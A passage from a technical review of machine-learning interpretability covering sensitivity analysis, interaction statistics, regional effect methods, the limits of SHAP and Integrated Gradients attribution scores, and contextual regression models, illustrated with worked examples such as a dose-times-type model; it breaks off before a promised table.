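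Qian and Mahdi (2020), in *Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences*, apply both methods to the model x₁² + x₂x₃ + x₄, with independent inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1:

| Input | Role in the model | Morris mean absolute effect | Morris spread | Sobol first-order | Sobol total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | squared | 1.04 | 0.58 | 0.403 | 0.403 |
| x₂ | multiplied by x₃ | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.094 | 0.126 |
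| x₃ | multiplied by x₂ | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.094 | 0.126 |
| x₄ | added | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.377 | 0.377 |

The input x₁ has the largest Morris spread, although it does not interact with any other input. Its effect varies only because of curvature, and the Morris spread does not separate curvature from interaction. The Sobol indices do, because an input's total index exceeds its first-order index only if it interacts with other inputs, and here that is true only of x₂ and x₃. Sobol indices need many more model runs, so Qian and Mahdi treat Morris mainly as a way to screen out inputs that hardly matter.

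Sobol's indices lose this clear meaning when inputs are dependent. If type equals the sign of dose, the same formulas give type a first-order and a total index of 0, because dose already determines the output, even though the model multiplies by type in every case. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, show the same problem in a linear model. When two inputs have a correlation of ρ, the variance that each total index measures is multiplied by 1 − ρ². At a correlation of 0.9, only 19% of that variance is left, although the coefficients are the same. Their alternative accumulates local effects along many separate paths through the data and measures the variance of the resulting curves, so opposite effects do not cancel before they are measured. In their tests, its rankings agreed closely with those of standard importance measures when the model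 extrapolated well, and were more reliable when the model extrapolated badly.

### How often published analyses look at only one context

Many analysts use none of these methods. Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 papers from 2012 to 2017, drawn from the most cited in each of 19 fields. Of the sensitivity analyses they could classify, 42% varied one input at a time around a single point. These made up about a third of all the papers, some of which had no sensitivity analysis or an unclear one. The models were clearly nonlinear in 61% of papers and clearly linear in only 7%.

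The dose and type example shows what such an analysis can miss. At a dose of 0 and type +1, changing only the dose gives a slope of +1, and switching only the type leaves the output unchanged. An analyst would naturally but wrongly conclude that dose always helps and that type is irrelevant.

More than 70% of the papers in immunology and microbiology used global methods, against about 20% in business and management and 10% in pharmacology and toxicology. In medicine, researchers often varied all inputs together to find out how uncertain a result was, then varied them one at a time to find out which mattered. They could have used the runs from the first step to do the second one better. Saltelli and colleagues suggest several reasons why researchers vary one input at a time. Doing so makes it obvious what caused the change in output, the model is less likely to crash near its usual settings,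 and showing the full uncertainty in the results may be unwelcome.

The review classified the papers' methods but did not redo their analyses, so it shows how many papers could have missed an interaction, not how many reached a wrong conclusion. It therefore does not support its title's claim that so many analyses are "false". However, the reviewers chose highly cited papers because they expected them to represent good practice, so the rest of the literature may be worse.

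### Measuring the strength of an interaction

Once an analyst knows that an effect varies, the next task is to find the input responsible. Friedman and Popescu's H-statistic, from 2008, compares the joint partial dependence of two inputs with the sum of their separate curves:

H² = sum of [PD₁₂ − PD₁ − PD₂]² / sum of [PD₁₂]²

The sums run over the cases, and all the curves are centred. If the inputs do not interact, the joint function equals the sum of the separate curves and H² is 0. In the original example, both separate curves are flat and the joint function is dose × type, so H² is 1. A second version measures the interaction between one input and all the others together.

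H² depends on the inputs' separate effects because they contribute to its denominator. Suppose the output is dose × type + 3 × dose. The slope of dose is now 4 for type +1 and 2 for type −1, so the types still differ by 2, but H² drops from 1 to 0.1. *REPID* (Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio, 2022) criticises the statistic for this dependence. There is also no agreed value above which an interaction counts as strong, and because H² is computed from partial dependence, it relies on predictions for input combinations outside the data. It can still rank candidates, but an analyst who wants to know how the interaction changes the effect has to look at the curves.

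### Splitting the data into regions

REPID looks for groups of cases within which the ICE curves have nearly the same shape. It works like a decision tree, but it sorts cases by the shape of their curves instead of by their outcomes:

1. Compute the centred ICE curves for the input of interest.
2. Add up the squared distances between the curves and their average, over all cases and all values of the input.
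3. For each other input and each possible cut-off, divide the cases into two groups and compute the same sum within each group, around that group's own average curve.
4. Keep the division with the smallest combined sum.
5. Repeat within each group until a stopping rule applies.

With two cases of each type and curves measured at doses of −1, 0 and 1, each curve contributes 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, so the sum before the split is 8. After the split by type, every curve matches its group's average and the sum is 0. Two regional effects replace the flat average curve, with a slope of +1 for type +1 and −1 for type −1.

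A harder example comes from the REPID paper. The slope of x₂ is −8, plus 8 if x₁ is positive, plus 16 if x₃ is zero. This gives four equally common slopes of −8, 0, 8 and 16. Splitting on x₃ separates {−8, 0} from {8, 16} and removes 80% of the variance in the slopes, while splitting on x₁ separates {−8, 8} from {0, 16} and removes only 20%. The algorithm should therefore choose x₃ first and then split both groups on x₁. A model trained on noisy data will reproduce these slopes only roughly, so the slopes will still vary somewhat within each final group.

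REPID handles one input of interest at a time, so different inputs may end up with different regions. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) presents GADGET, which looks for a single set of regions that suits several inputs. It adds up the heterogeneity of all the inputs of interest before choosing a split, and it can use ALE slopes or SHAP values instead of ICE curves. In a bike-sharing dataset, for example, the hour of the day has a different average effect on working days than on other days, and the overall curve represents neither group well.

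The main demonstration of GADGET is much like the dose and type example. The slope of x₁ is 3 when x₃ is positive and −3 otherwise. A small neural network trained on 500 cases explained 94% of the variance in new data, but its partial dependence curve for x₁ was almost flat. GADGET split the data once, at x₃ = −0.003, which removed about 98% of the heterogeneity in the effect of x₁. In a second version, x₁ equalled x₃ plus a little noise, much as type equals the sign of dose in the changed example. The ICE curves then ran far into regions without data. GADGET still found the right input and roughly the right cut-off when it used ALE slopes.

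### Depth, sample size and stopping rules

In theory, GADGET can keep splitting until no heterogeneity is left, if it can split on every input involved in the interactions. In practice, this can produce dozens of regions, and studying dozens of curves is not much better than studying the original cases. A shallow tree is readable but leaves the weaker interactions inside its regions.

The stopping rule determines which of these an analyst gets. In the example with slopes of −8, 0, 8 and 16, the first split removes 80% of the heterogeneity, and each of the next two removes 10%. An analyst who requires each split to remove at least 15% gets two regions, whose average slopes are −4 and 12. The analyst would then report that x₂ lowers the output in the first region, though it has no effect in half of the cases there. Reporting the heterogeneity that remains in each region would warn readers of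 this.

A rule that stops when the best split brings no improvement has a different weakness, which is that it can stop too early. Suppose the effect of dose depends on two yes-or-no inputs, and is +1 if they agree and −1 if they differ. Splitting on either input alone leaves both slopes equally common in each group, so the first split brings no improvement and the algorithm stops, even though splitting on the other input next would have removed all the heterogeneity. High remaining heterogeneity in a tree with few splits is a reason to try a deeper one.

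Each split also leaves fewer cases per region. With even splits, 500 cases become 125 in each of four regions and about 31 in each of sixteen. With 31 cases, an ALE curve with 20 intervals would have one or two cases per interval. Small groups also make chance findings likely, because an algorithm that tries hundreds of cut-offs will always find one that reduces the sum a little. A simple safeguard is to choose the regions on one part of the data and measure the heterogeneity on another.

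### False regions

When inputs are correlated, a region may be labeled with the wrong one. If the effect of dose depends on patient type and most patients of type +1 attend the same clinic, splitting by clinic will also reduce the heterogeneity. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* acknowledges that its algorithm may split on either of two strongly correlated inputs. Both splits describe where the effect differs, but a reader who sees "clinic A" may look for a cause in the clinic.

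Correlation between inputs can also create heterogeneity where the data contain no interaction. ICE curves run through off-data inputs, where a flexible model may behave erratically, and the algorithm treats that behaviour like any other difference in shape. GADGET's developers propose a test called PINT for deciding which inputs really interact. The analyst shuffles the outcomes among the cases, which destroys any relationship with the inputs but keeps the correlations between them. The analyst then retrains the model, measures each input's heterogeneity and repeats the procedure many times. An input counts as interacting only if its heterogeneity is larger in the original model than in nearly all of the models trained on shuffled outcomes.

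This test guards against noise, but it requires retraining the model for every shuffle. It may be less effective against extrapolation, because shuffling removes the inputs' separate effects along with their interactions. The retrained models therefore have no strong trends to extrapolate, whereas the real model may. A useful second test is to check whether a split still helps when GADGET uses ALE slopes, because those are computed close to the data.

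### Effects that change gradually

Regions suit an effect that switches between a few values, but many effects change gradually. If output = x₁ × x₃ and x₃ is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the slope of x₁ takes every value in that range. Two equal regions remove 75% of the variance in the slopes, four remove 94% and eight remove 98%. The regions approximate a gradual change with a series of steps, and the boundaries between them don't correspond to anything in the model.

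*SAILS* (Heiß, Herbinger and colleagues, June 2026) replaces the staircase with smooth curves. It starts from the same local differences as ALE. Among cases with the same value of the input of interest, any difference in slope must come from interactions. So within each interval, SAILS models the slopes as a sum of smooth curves, one for each of the other inputs. A curve that is clearly not flat indicates an interaction with that input, and its shape shows how the effect changes.

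Comparing the curves across intervals then shows the form of the interaction. If the curve for x₃ is the same in every interval, the interaction is linear in the input of interest, as in dose × type. If the curve keeps its shape but changes in size, the interaction is a product of two separate functions, such as x₁² × x₃. If the shape changes, as with sin(πx₁x₃), SAILS plots a curve for each interval.

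Heiß and colleagues tested this on known formulas with nine inputs, three of them irrelevant. They drew 1,000 cases and repeated each test 30 times. With independent inputs and only pairwise interactions, SAILS detected the interacting inputs with very few false alarms and sorted the forms perfectly. With correlated inputs, it still detected interactions but became unreliable at recognising products. For one input with a correlation of about 0.85 to the input of interest, SAILS could not compute the product score. Interactions among three inputs also degraded that score considerably. For these main results, they applied SAILS to the true formulas, which removes the errors that a trained model would add.

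They also applied it to a model of electricity use in Tetouan, Morocco, that explained 92% of the variance in its test data. For solar radiation, the test flagged all six other inputs as interacting, with nominal p-values as low as 10⁻²⁵⁰. Heiß and colleagues treat these p-values only as a rough guide, because the slopes come straight from the model and contain no random error. The plots are more informative. They show that predicted consumption rises when radiation and temperature are both low, and also when both are high. This fits demand for heating and lighting in the first case and for cooling in the second. That explanation is plausible, but it can't be checked independently with these data.

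### When one averaged number is enough

A single average is enough to answer some questions, even when effects vary widely. To find the total change in predicted rentals if every day were 5 °C warmer, a bike company can multiply the average effect of 307 by the number of days. The differences between days do not affect this total, but they matter when the company decides where and when to put the bikes.

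To describe an input's effect in individual cases with one number, an analyst needs to show that the effect varies little across the data compared with its average size. *Effector* (2024) describes a Python package that reports how much each input moves the prediction, how much its effect varies, and how much of the model's variance the effect curves reproduce together. In the original dose and type example, the overall curves reproduce none of the variance, while the curves for dose within each type reproduce all of it.

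A neural network from quantum physics passes the check reasonably well. In *Learning Minimal Representations of Fermionic Ground States*, Frohnert, Koridon and Polla (2025) trained a network to compress descriptions of interacting electrons on a chain of sites and then reconstruct them. For a chain of six sites, the encoder, which does the compressing, turns 18 measured quantities into 5 numbers, so its Jacobian has 90 slopes. They computed these slopes for each of 10,000 cases, and the standard deviations of the slopes added up to about 16% of the sum of their average sizes. The encoder therefore behaves almost like a linear function on these data, despite its four nonlinear layers, and its average Jacobian can be read much like a table of coefficients. It shows that the compressed numbers depend mainly on how many electrons occupy each site and how often two electrons share a site, and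 much less on the links between neighbouring sites.

The 16% is a total over all 90 slopes, so a slope with an average near zero could still change sign from case to case. The figure also applies only to cases like those in the data. A nearly linear encoder does not mean that a linear network can replace the whole network. When Frohnert and colleagues replaced each half with a single linear layer, the reconstruction error became about a hundred times larger.

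## Reading attribution scores without mistaking them for effects

Averaged and regional effects describe how an input acts across many cases. A single prediction is usually explained with attribution scores, each giving the share of the prediction credited to one input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are the best-known ways to compute them. In the dose and type example, an input can have a positive score even though raising it would not raise the output, or a score of zero even though the model uses it.

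### How SHAP computes a score

SHAP adapts the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the inputs. For any set S of inputs, let v(S) be the model's average output when the inputs in S keep their values from the case and background data supply the rest. With p inputs, the score of input j is

score of j = sum over all sets S without j of [|S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p!] × [v(S and j) − v(S)]

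where |S| is the number of inputs in S. This amounts to switching the inputs from background values to the case's values one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the change that comes with input j.

Take a case with dose −0.5 and type +1, and background data in which both types are equally common and the average dose is zero:

| Inputs taken from the case | Average output |
|---|---|
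| none | 0 |
| dose only | −0.5 × 0 = 0 |
| type only | 0 × 1 = 0 |
| both | −0.5 |

Changing dose first changes the output by 0, and changing it second changes the output by −0.5. Dose's score is the average, −0.25, and type gets the same score by the same calculation. Yet the slope for dose is +1, so raising the dose from −0.5 to −0.4 raises the output. The score is negative because this dose is lower than usual, and when type is +1, a lower dose gives a lower output. At the usual dose of 0, the score is 0, although the slope is still +1.

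Attribution scores and slopes measure different things, even in a linear model. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives the SHAP score in a linear model as the coefficient times the difference between the input's value and its mean. In Ding's model of reading scores, a student 10 points below average in mathematics gets a SHAP score of −5.04 for mathematics, although the coefficient is +0.504. Dividing the SHAP score by the input's difference from the mean recovers the coefficient, but this method fails for curved models. If output = x² and the background is spread evenly from −2 to 4, the SHAP score at x = −1 is 1 − 4 = −3. Dividing that by the difference from the mean, −2, gives +1.5, while the slope is −2.

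The background data can also change the sign of a score. In an example from *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025), the output is x₁ − x₂², and x₂ is 4, where the output's slope with respect to x₂ is −8. The score of x₂ is −3 when the background values of x₂ range from 2 to 5, but +12 when they range from 2 to 8.

SHAP as described here fills in background values without regard to the values already fixed, so it runs the model on off-data inputs whenever inputs are correlated. Another version averages only over background cases that share the fixed values. This avoids off-data inputs but can credit an input that the model never uses. Suppose the output is the dose, and type always equals the sign of dose. For a case with dose 0.5 and type +1, this version gives each input 0.25, because knowing the type alone raises the expected output from 0 to 0.5.

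### Integrated Gradients and its baseline

Integrated Gradients compares the case with a baseline, usually one reference input such as all zeros or a black image. It moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the case x, averages the slope for each input along the way, and multiplies by the distance that the input has moved:

score of j = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫ ∂f/∂xⱼ at x′ + α(x − x′) dα, with α running from 0 to 1

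For the case with dose −0.5 and type +1, three baselines give three different accounts:

| Baseline (dose, type) | Output at baseline | Score of dose | Score of type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| −1, −1 | 1 | 0 | −1.5 |
| −1, +1 | −1 | +0.5 | 0 |

The slope for dose at the case is +1 throughout. The first baseline matches the SHAP scores, but it sets type to 0, a value no case has.

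### Completeness and linearity

In both tables, the scores add up to the output for the case minus the output for the reference, a property called completeness. SHAP always has this property, and Integrated Gradients has it for models that are smooth enough. Both methods also satisfy linearity, so if a model is a sum of one function per input, each input's score equals the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

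Together, the two properties fix every score in an additive model:

score of j = fⱼ(xⱼ) − average of fⱼ over the background

For an additive model, it is useful to plot an input's scores against its values across many cases. The plot traces the input's curve, shifted up or down, and shows its slope. But a single score depends only on the curve's height at one point and its average height elsewhere, so it doesn't show whether the curve is rising or falling at that point.

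### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general result based on this gap. It concerns a user who sees a score for one case and wants to know how the model behaves when one input moves by up to δ in either direction. The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, under two assumptions. The input must be able to vary continuously around the case, with some of the background data lying outside the range of interest. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with straight lines outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second condition.

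The proof constructs a model for any wanted combination of local behaviour and score. It fixes the behaviour near the case, then tilts a line outside the range until the background average produces the wanted score. For example, take one input at x = 0, a range of ±0.2 and a background spread evenly from −1 to 1:

| Model | Slope up to x = 0.2 | Slope beyond x = 0.2 | Output at x = 0 | Background average | Score |
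|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | +1 | −1.5 | 0 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| Falling | −1 | −3.5 | 0 | −0.4 | 0.4 |

A user who sees only the score of 0.4 must treat both models alike.

"No better than random guessing" means that no rule based on the score has a better worst-case guarantee than guessing. Suppose the user applies a rule to the score to decide whether the model is rising or falling. The rule's specificity is its lowest success rate over all rising models, and its sensitivity is its lowest success rate over all falling ones. The theorem shows that specificity can't exceed 1 − sensitivity. Guessing already reaches this limit, since tossing a coin gives 50% for both, and always answering "rising" gives 100% specificity and 0% sensitivity. Transforming the score doesn't help, because the theorem covers every rule based on it.

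This is a worst case over all models in the class, so it does not mean that scores mislead half the time in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove an average result for a much simpler class, axⁿ − x, where the coefficient a is drawn from a normal distribution. At x = 1, under a condition on the background, the score and the slope have different signs in more than a quarter of these models. The slope, by contrast, always shows whether a sufficiently small change matters.

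### Two replies to the theorem

One reply is that attribution scores were never meant to describe local behaviour. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (2024) treats an explanation as a statistic of the model, useful for answering one well-specified question but never all of them. On this view, blaming SHAP for missing the slope is like blaming an average for missing the spread. I think this defends the mathematics correctly, but it does little to protect users from misreading the scores.

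Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the survival result. The theorem rules out this inference.

Another reply is that real models are more constrained than the constructed ones. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) make this precise in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions that the prediction for the case alone does not. SHAP scores are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative once the depth has a limit. Slopes are also uninformative for differentiable functions in general, because a tiny wiggle can give a function any slope at one point. They become informative if the slope can change only at a limited rate.

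Assumptions about the model help, but not enough to support the reply. A score can rule out some pattern of predictions without revealing the direction of an effect. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that their theorem still applies to SHAP when the model's steepness is limited. The misreading happens even with dose times type, which is about as simple as an interaction can be. A blog commentary, *explainable ai works but only when we dont need it* (2023), adds that guarantees tend to hold in the simple settings where people least need an explanation.

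### Tests on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested whether the scores work on models trained in the ordinary way. They used five tabular datasets, on subjects such as credit approval and the age of shellfish, and three image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten networks from different random starting points and computed scores for 20 test examples. To find the true local behaviour, they ran each network on 20 copies of each example, varying one input by up to 10% of its spread in the data in either direction.

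In the recourse task, the user decides whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output, and raises it if its score exceeds a threshold. In the spurious-feature task, the user decides whether the output is unusually sensitive to an input, using only the size of the score. Across 40 thresholds, SHAP and Integrated Gradients stayed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain slopes, SmoothGrad (which averages slopes over noisy copies of the case) and LIME (which fits a small linear model around the case) did much better on some of the tabular tasks. On images, all methods were close to random guessing.

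The recourse result has a simpler explanation than the theorem. In a linear model, a SHAP score has the same sign as the coefficient when the input is above its mean and the opposite sign when it is below, so the rule would fail about half the time even for linear models. This also fits the finding that Integrated Gradients generally did better when the baseline was each input's minimum rather than its mean, since no input can be below its minimum. The experiment is a fair test of how people use scores, but it does not show that the scores contain no usable information. The spurious-feature results are harder to explain this way, because the rule used there ignored the sign.

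As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues propose querying the model directly. If the output cannot change faster than a known rate, enough runs at random points in the range will detect any sensitivity above a chosen size, without false alarms. In their example, a user wants to know whether changing ten pixels by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 runs detect this over 90% of the time. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs the user varies together, and for a single input five runs are enough to exceed 90% detection. In the dose and type example, one extra run at a dose of −0.4 is enough to determine the direction of the effect.

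### Watermarks on cats and dogs

Developers also use scores to find shortcuts, meaning features that predict the outcome in the training data but not elsewhere. In a well-known study, an attribution method highlighted a photographer's watermark in pictures of horses, and the watermark turned out to be a shortcut. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such highlighting depends on what the model has learned.

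The study used 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs to train networks in three settings. In the confounded setting, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the balanced setting, half of each had one, so it carried no information about the animal. In the last setting, no training picture had a watermark. The accuracy measure was AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture. The confounded models scored 0.92 on pictures like their training data but only 0.79 on balanced ones, so they had clearly learned to use the watermark as a shortcut. The balanced models scored about 0.89 on both.

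The attribution scores did not reflect this difference. Five methods, including Integrated Gradients and a version of SHAP, assigned the watermarked area about twice the picture's average importance in all three settings, and about the average when the watermark was absent. The presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this relative importance, while whether the watermark had been informative in training explained 2% to 3%. An edge-detection filter, which does not use the model, gave a similar pattern.

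When Clark and colleagues included the models that had never seen a watermark, the training setting explained 8% to 31% of the variation. But the watermark's importance was highest in those models, the opposite of what someone looking for shortcuts would expect.

Reversing the colour code, so that dark pixels had high values, left the pictures and the accuracy essentially unchanged. But the watermark now lowered the importance of its area in all three settings for two of the five methods, and in two settings for Integrated Gradients. This may be because Integrated Gradients multiplies by each pixel's distance from the baseline, so with a baseline of zero, pixels with high values tend to get large scores.

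A balanced model may still respond to the watermark, for instance to discount it when it covers part of the animal. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reports that SHAP, Integrated Gradients and LIME all give non-zero scores to such inputs, which help a model correct for noise but have no association with the outcome. The scores could then be accurate about the model but useless for detecting shortcuts, because a high score would fit both a shortcut and a harmless correction. The drop from 0.92 to 0.79 on pictures without the link did distinguish the two. Clark and colleagues tested one type of network with default settings and used only the absolute size of the scores, so other choices might do better.

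Their result also weakens a common practical defence. *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* argues from experience that different methods, used together, usually give a coherent picture. But Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Even when the five methods agreed about the watermark, their agreement was not evidence of a shortcut.

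### Interaction scores

Other defenders accept that one number per input hides the context and propose reporting interactions as well. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt, 2022) describes n-Shapley values, a family of scores that adds terms for groups of up to n inputs. These scores recover any model whose interactions involve at most n inputs. Ordinary SHAP is the case n = 1, which recovers only models without interactions.

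For two inputs, the interaction term is v(both) − v(dose only) − v(type only) + v(none). In the running example this is −0.5, and the separate scores of dose and type become 0. This describes the example better than scores of −0.25 each, because the whole departure from the average comes from the combination. Oh's labels, described earlier, serve a similar purpose. But the −0.5 is still a comparison with the background, and it is negative even though the slope for dose is positive.

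Changing the reference solves more of the problem. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) divides up the effect of a specific proposed change, including its interactions, instead of comparing the case with a generic baseline. If the change raises the dose from −0.5 to 0.5 and leaves the type the same, completeness requires that dose receive the whole difference of +1, so its score equals the finite effect. Attribution adds something only when several inputs change together and someone wants to divide the result among them.

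### Regional scores

In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2026) object that SHAP scores mix in parts of the model that are inactive in the case being explained. Their example model outputs x₁ + x₂ if x₆ is zero or negative and x₃ + x₄ if it is positive, with all inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1. When x₆ is negative, the model does not use x₃, but SHAP still averages over background cases where x₆ is positive. As a result, x₃ gets a score of x₃/4, while x₁ gets 3x₁/4. If x₃ is 0.8 and x₁ is 0.2, the unused x₃ scores 0.2, more than the 0.15 for the active x₁.

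Their alternative, R-LOCO, measures how much the prediction error in each case grows when the model lacks an input. It then groups cases with similar patterns of growth and averages within each group. On the example above, R-LOCO's top-ranked inputs were the active ones 97% of the time, compared with 53% for LIME and 41% for SHAP. On a harder model with products of inputs, R-LOCO fell to 67%, while LIME and SHAP were both at 44%.

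The 41% figure is hard to reconcile with the formula. Active inputs get three times the weight of unused ones, so exact SHAP scores should rank the active inputs highest about 80% of the time. The mixing is real, but exact scores would probably produce a smaller gap than the one reported.

R-LOCO also has trouble with the dose and type example. Amoukou and Brunel discuss an equivalent model and note that leaving out either input increases the squared error by dose², whatever the type, so the method cannot separate the types. They suggest adding the signed change in the prediction, but this doesn't fully work, because a case with dose 0.5 and type +1 then has the same values as one with dose −0.5 and type −1. REPID and GADGET do separate the types, because they compare the shapes of curves instead of amounts of importance.

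### Robustness against useful advice

Someone refused a loan by a model may want to know what to change. In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) require attribution scores used for this purpose to point towards a sufficient improvement whenever one is within the person's reach. They also require the scores to be robust, so that a small change in the person's inputs never changes the scores abruptly. They prove that for some continuous models, no attribution method can meet both requirements.

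Suppose a user of the model x² can change x by at most 1 and wants to raise the output by at least 0.5. When x is below −0.25, only decreasing it works, and when x is above 0.25, only increasing it works. In between, either works. For its sign to show which way to move, an attribution score must be negative below −0.25 and positive above 0.25. If the score is continuous, it must be zero somewhere in between, where it indicates no direction even though either would work.

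The same thing happens in a system that rejects profile pictures with too little contrast between person and background. When the two are equally bright, either darkening or lightening the background would increase the contrast. For one such picture, SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad all produced flat maps that showed neither option.

This result does not depend on completeness, so it also applies to regional scores, which are constant within a region but jump at its boundary and so are not robust. The conflict is narrower than the one in Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem because it arises where the best direction switches, and linear models can avoid it. Fokkema and colleagues suggest listing several options instead of one. At x = 0, the user would be advised to move at least 0.71 in either direction.

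### Which questions a score can answer

A score can be interpreted only with its reference, so a report should state the background data or baseline and how the method replaces missing inputs. Rankings need particular care when inputs are correlated. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows that these rankings can reverse between models that predict equally well.

| Question | Can a score answer it? | More direct measurement |
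|---|---|---|
| Why does this prediction differ from the reference? | Yes, though the method's own convention divides up the interactions | Interaction scores show how much comes from combinations |
| Would raising this input raise the output? | No | Raise it and run the model again |
| Does the model ignore this input here? | No, a score of zero can hide a steep slope | Run the model across the relevant range |
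| What would a planned change do? | Only if the planned change defines the reference | Run the model on the changed case |
| Has the model learned a shortcut? | No, a score can only suggest a candidate | Test the model on data without the link |
| What should this person change? | Not reliably | Search for changes that work and list several |

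## Building a model whose coefficients change visibly with context

The methods described so far start from a finished model. An analyst who has not yet chosen a model can pick a design that gives every input a coefficient in every case, so that each prediction is a short sum anyone can check by hand. In some of these designs, the coefficient is not the input's effect, even though it looks like one.

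### Varying-coefficient models

In 1993, the statisticians Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani kept the linear equation but let each coefficient change with context:

output = b₀(z) + b₁(z)x₁ + … + bₖ(z)xₖ

Here z stands for the inputs that set the context, and x₁ to xₖ are the inputs whose effects the analyst wants to read. In *The Contextual Lasso*, Thompson, Dezfouli and Kohn (2023) fit a model of this kind to house prices in Beijing, with longitude and latitude as z. In the inner city, where older buildings typically have no elevator, a higher floor lowers the price per square metre. Further out, the floor hardly matters. Renovation raises the price everywhere, most of all in the inner city, though Thompson and colleagues had constrained the model so that this effect could not be negative.

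The review *Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes the older way of estimating such models. For each location, the analyst weights each sale by how close it is, then fits an ordinary regression to the weighted data to get that location's coefficients. With ten context inputs instead of two, hardly any cases lie close together, so newer versions use trees or neural networks.

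Zakrisson and Lindholm (2024), in *A tree-based varying coefficient model*, start from the coefficients of an ordinary regression and add small trees to one coefficient at a time:

bⱼ(z) = ordinary coefficient + correction for context z

The training procedure stops adding trees to a coefficient when more trees no longer reduce the error on held-out data. A coefficient that needs no correction stays constant, so a reader can see where the model differs from an ordinary regression.

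### Contextual regression

Liu and Wang (2017), in *Contextual Regression*, let a neural network write a new linear model for each case:

output = g(c₁(x)x₁ + … + cₙ(x)xₙ + b)

The function g is the identity for ordinary regression and the logistic function for yes-or-no outcomes. The network computes the context weights c₁ to cₙ from all the inputs x, and these weights then multiply the same inputs. Here x serves as its own context, while in the Beijing model the location only sets the coefficients.

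Liu and Wang first tested whether training recovers weights that they had chosen. They simulated sequences of 50 inputs, with 100,000 cases in each run. The true weight of each input depended on its own value and, through square roots and squares, on its neighbours' values. They compared the learned weights with the true ones by cosine distance, which is 0 for two lists of weights in the same proportions and 1 for unrelated ones. The distance was about 0.02 without noise, 0.03 when random noise could change each output by up to 80%, and 0.08 when it could change outputs tenfold.

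This is an impressive recovery, but Liu and Wang drew the inputs from a very uneven distribution, partly to make it less likely that other weights would fit equally well. The test therefore shows that training can find the intended weights, but it doesn't show that training will find them when other weights fit the data equally well.

### The open-chromatin study

Liu and Wang's main application was predicting how open each site in the genome is. Cells wrap DNA around proteins called histones, and other molecules can reach the DNA where the packing is loose, which biologists call open chromatin. Histones carry chemical modifications, or marks, and Liu and Wang used 27 of these marks to make the predictions. For each site, they used the marks up to 10,000 DNA letters away on either side, dividing this stretch into 100 segments. To avoid computing 2,700 separate weights, they multiplied a weight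 for each mark by a weight for each distance.

In a line of human embryonic stem cells called H1, the predictions had these correlations with the measurements:

| Model | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Ordinary linear regression | 0.586 |
| Best linear model (lasso, which pushes small coefficients to zero) | 0.614 |
| LSTM, a neural network for sequences | 0.817 |
| Contextual regression | 0.825 |

The large increase from 0.614 to 0.825 shows how much a single set of coefficients misses. The difference between 0.825 and 0.817 is too small to matter. In a supplementary test, contextual regression with all 27 marks also scored 0.817. These results suggest that writing the network as a weighted sum did not reduce its accuracy here.

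To look for patterns, Liu and Wang multiplied each weight by its input at the sites the model had correctly predicted to be open, and sorted the results into 20 clusters. In 13 of the H1 clusters, a few well-known marks within 300 letters of the site dominated. One unusual cluster, with 4.2% of the sites, depended mainly on a mark called H3K27me3, spread over almost the whole 20,000 letters. Few earlier papers had connected this mark with open chromatin. The pattern appeared in both embryonic stem cell lines but in none of the three other lines. This fits earlier research on stem cells, which gives the pattern some support from outside the model.

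Liu and Wang also report two patterns as new in H9, the other stem cell line. The mark H3K18ac dominated 9.7% of the sites, and H3K23me2 dominated 5.6%. They inspected some of these regions by eye and found strong H3K18ac signals near the sites, sometimes alongside other marks. These patterns are good candidates for experiments. But weight times input is a mark's share of the prediction, like an attribution score with a baseline of zero, and does not show what would happen if the mark changed.

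### Why context weights are not effects

In an ordinary regression, the coefficient of an input equals its slope. With context weights, changing an input also changes the weights, and the slope includes both changes:

∂output/∂xⱼ = cⱼ(x) + x₁ ∂c₁/∂xⱼ + x₂ ∂c₂/∂xⱼ + … + xₙ ∂cₙ/∂xⱼ

When g is the identity, an input's context weight is only the first term of its slope. In Liu and Wang's simulation, when every input is 1, an input in the middle of the sequence has a true weight of 0.020 and a slope of 0.031. Even if a network recovered the true weights perfectly, using this weight as the slope would understate the slope by about a third.

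The dose and type example shows a deeper problem. The model can place the weight "type" on dose and 0 on type, or 0 on dose and the weight "dose" on type. Both give dose × type. There are infinitely many other versions, because adding k × type to the weight on dose and subtracting k × dose from the weight on type leaves every output unchanged. For a case with dose 0.5 and type +1, three of them look like this:

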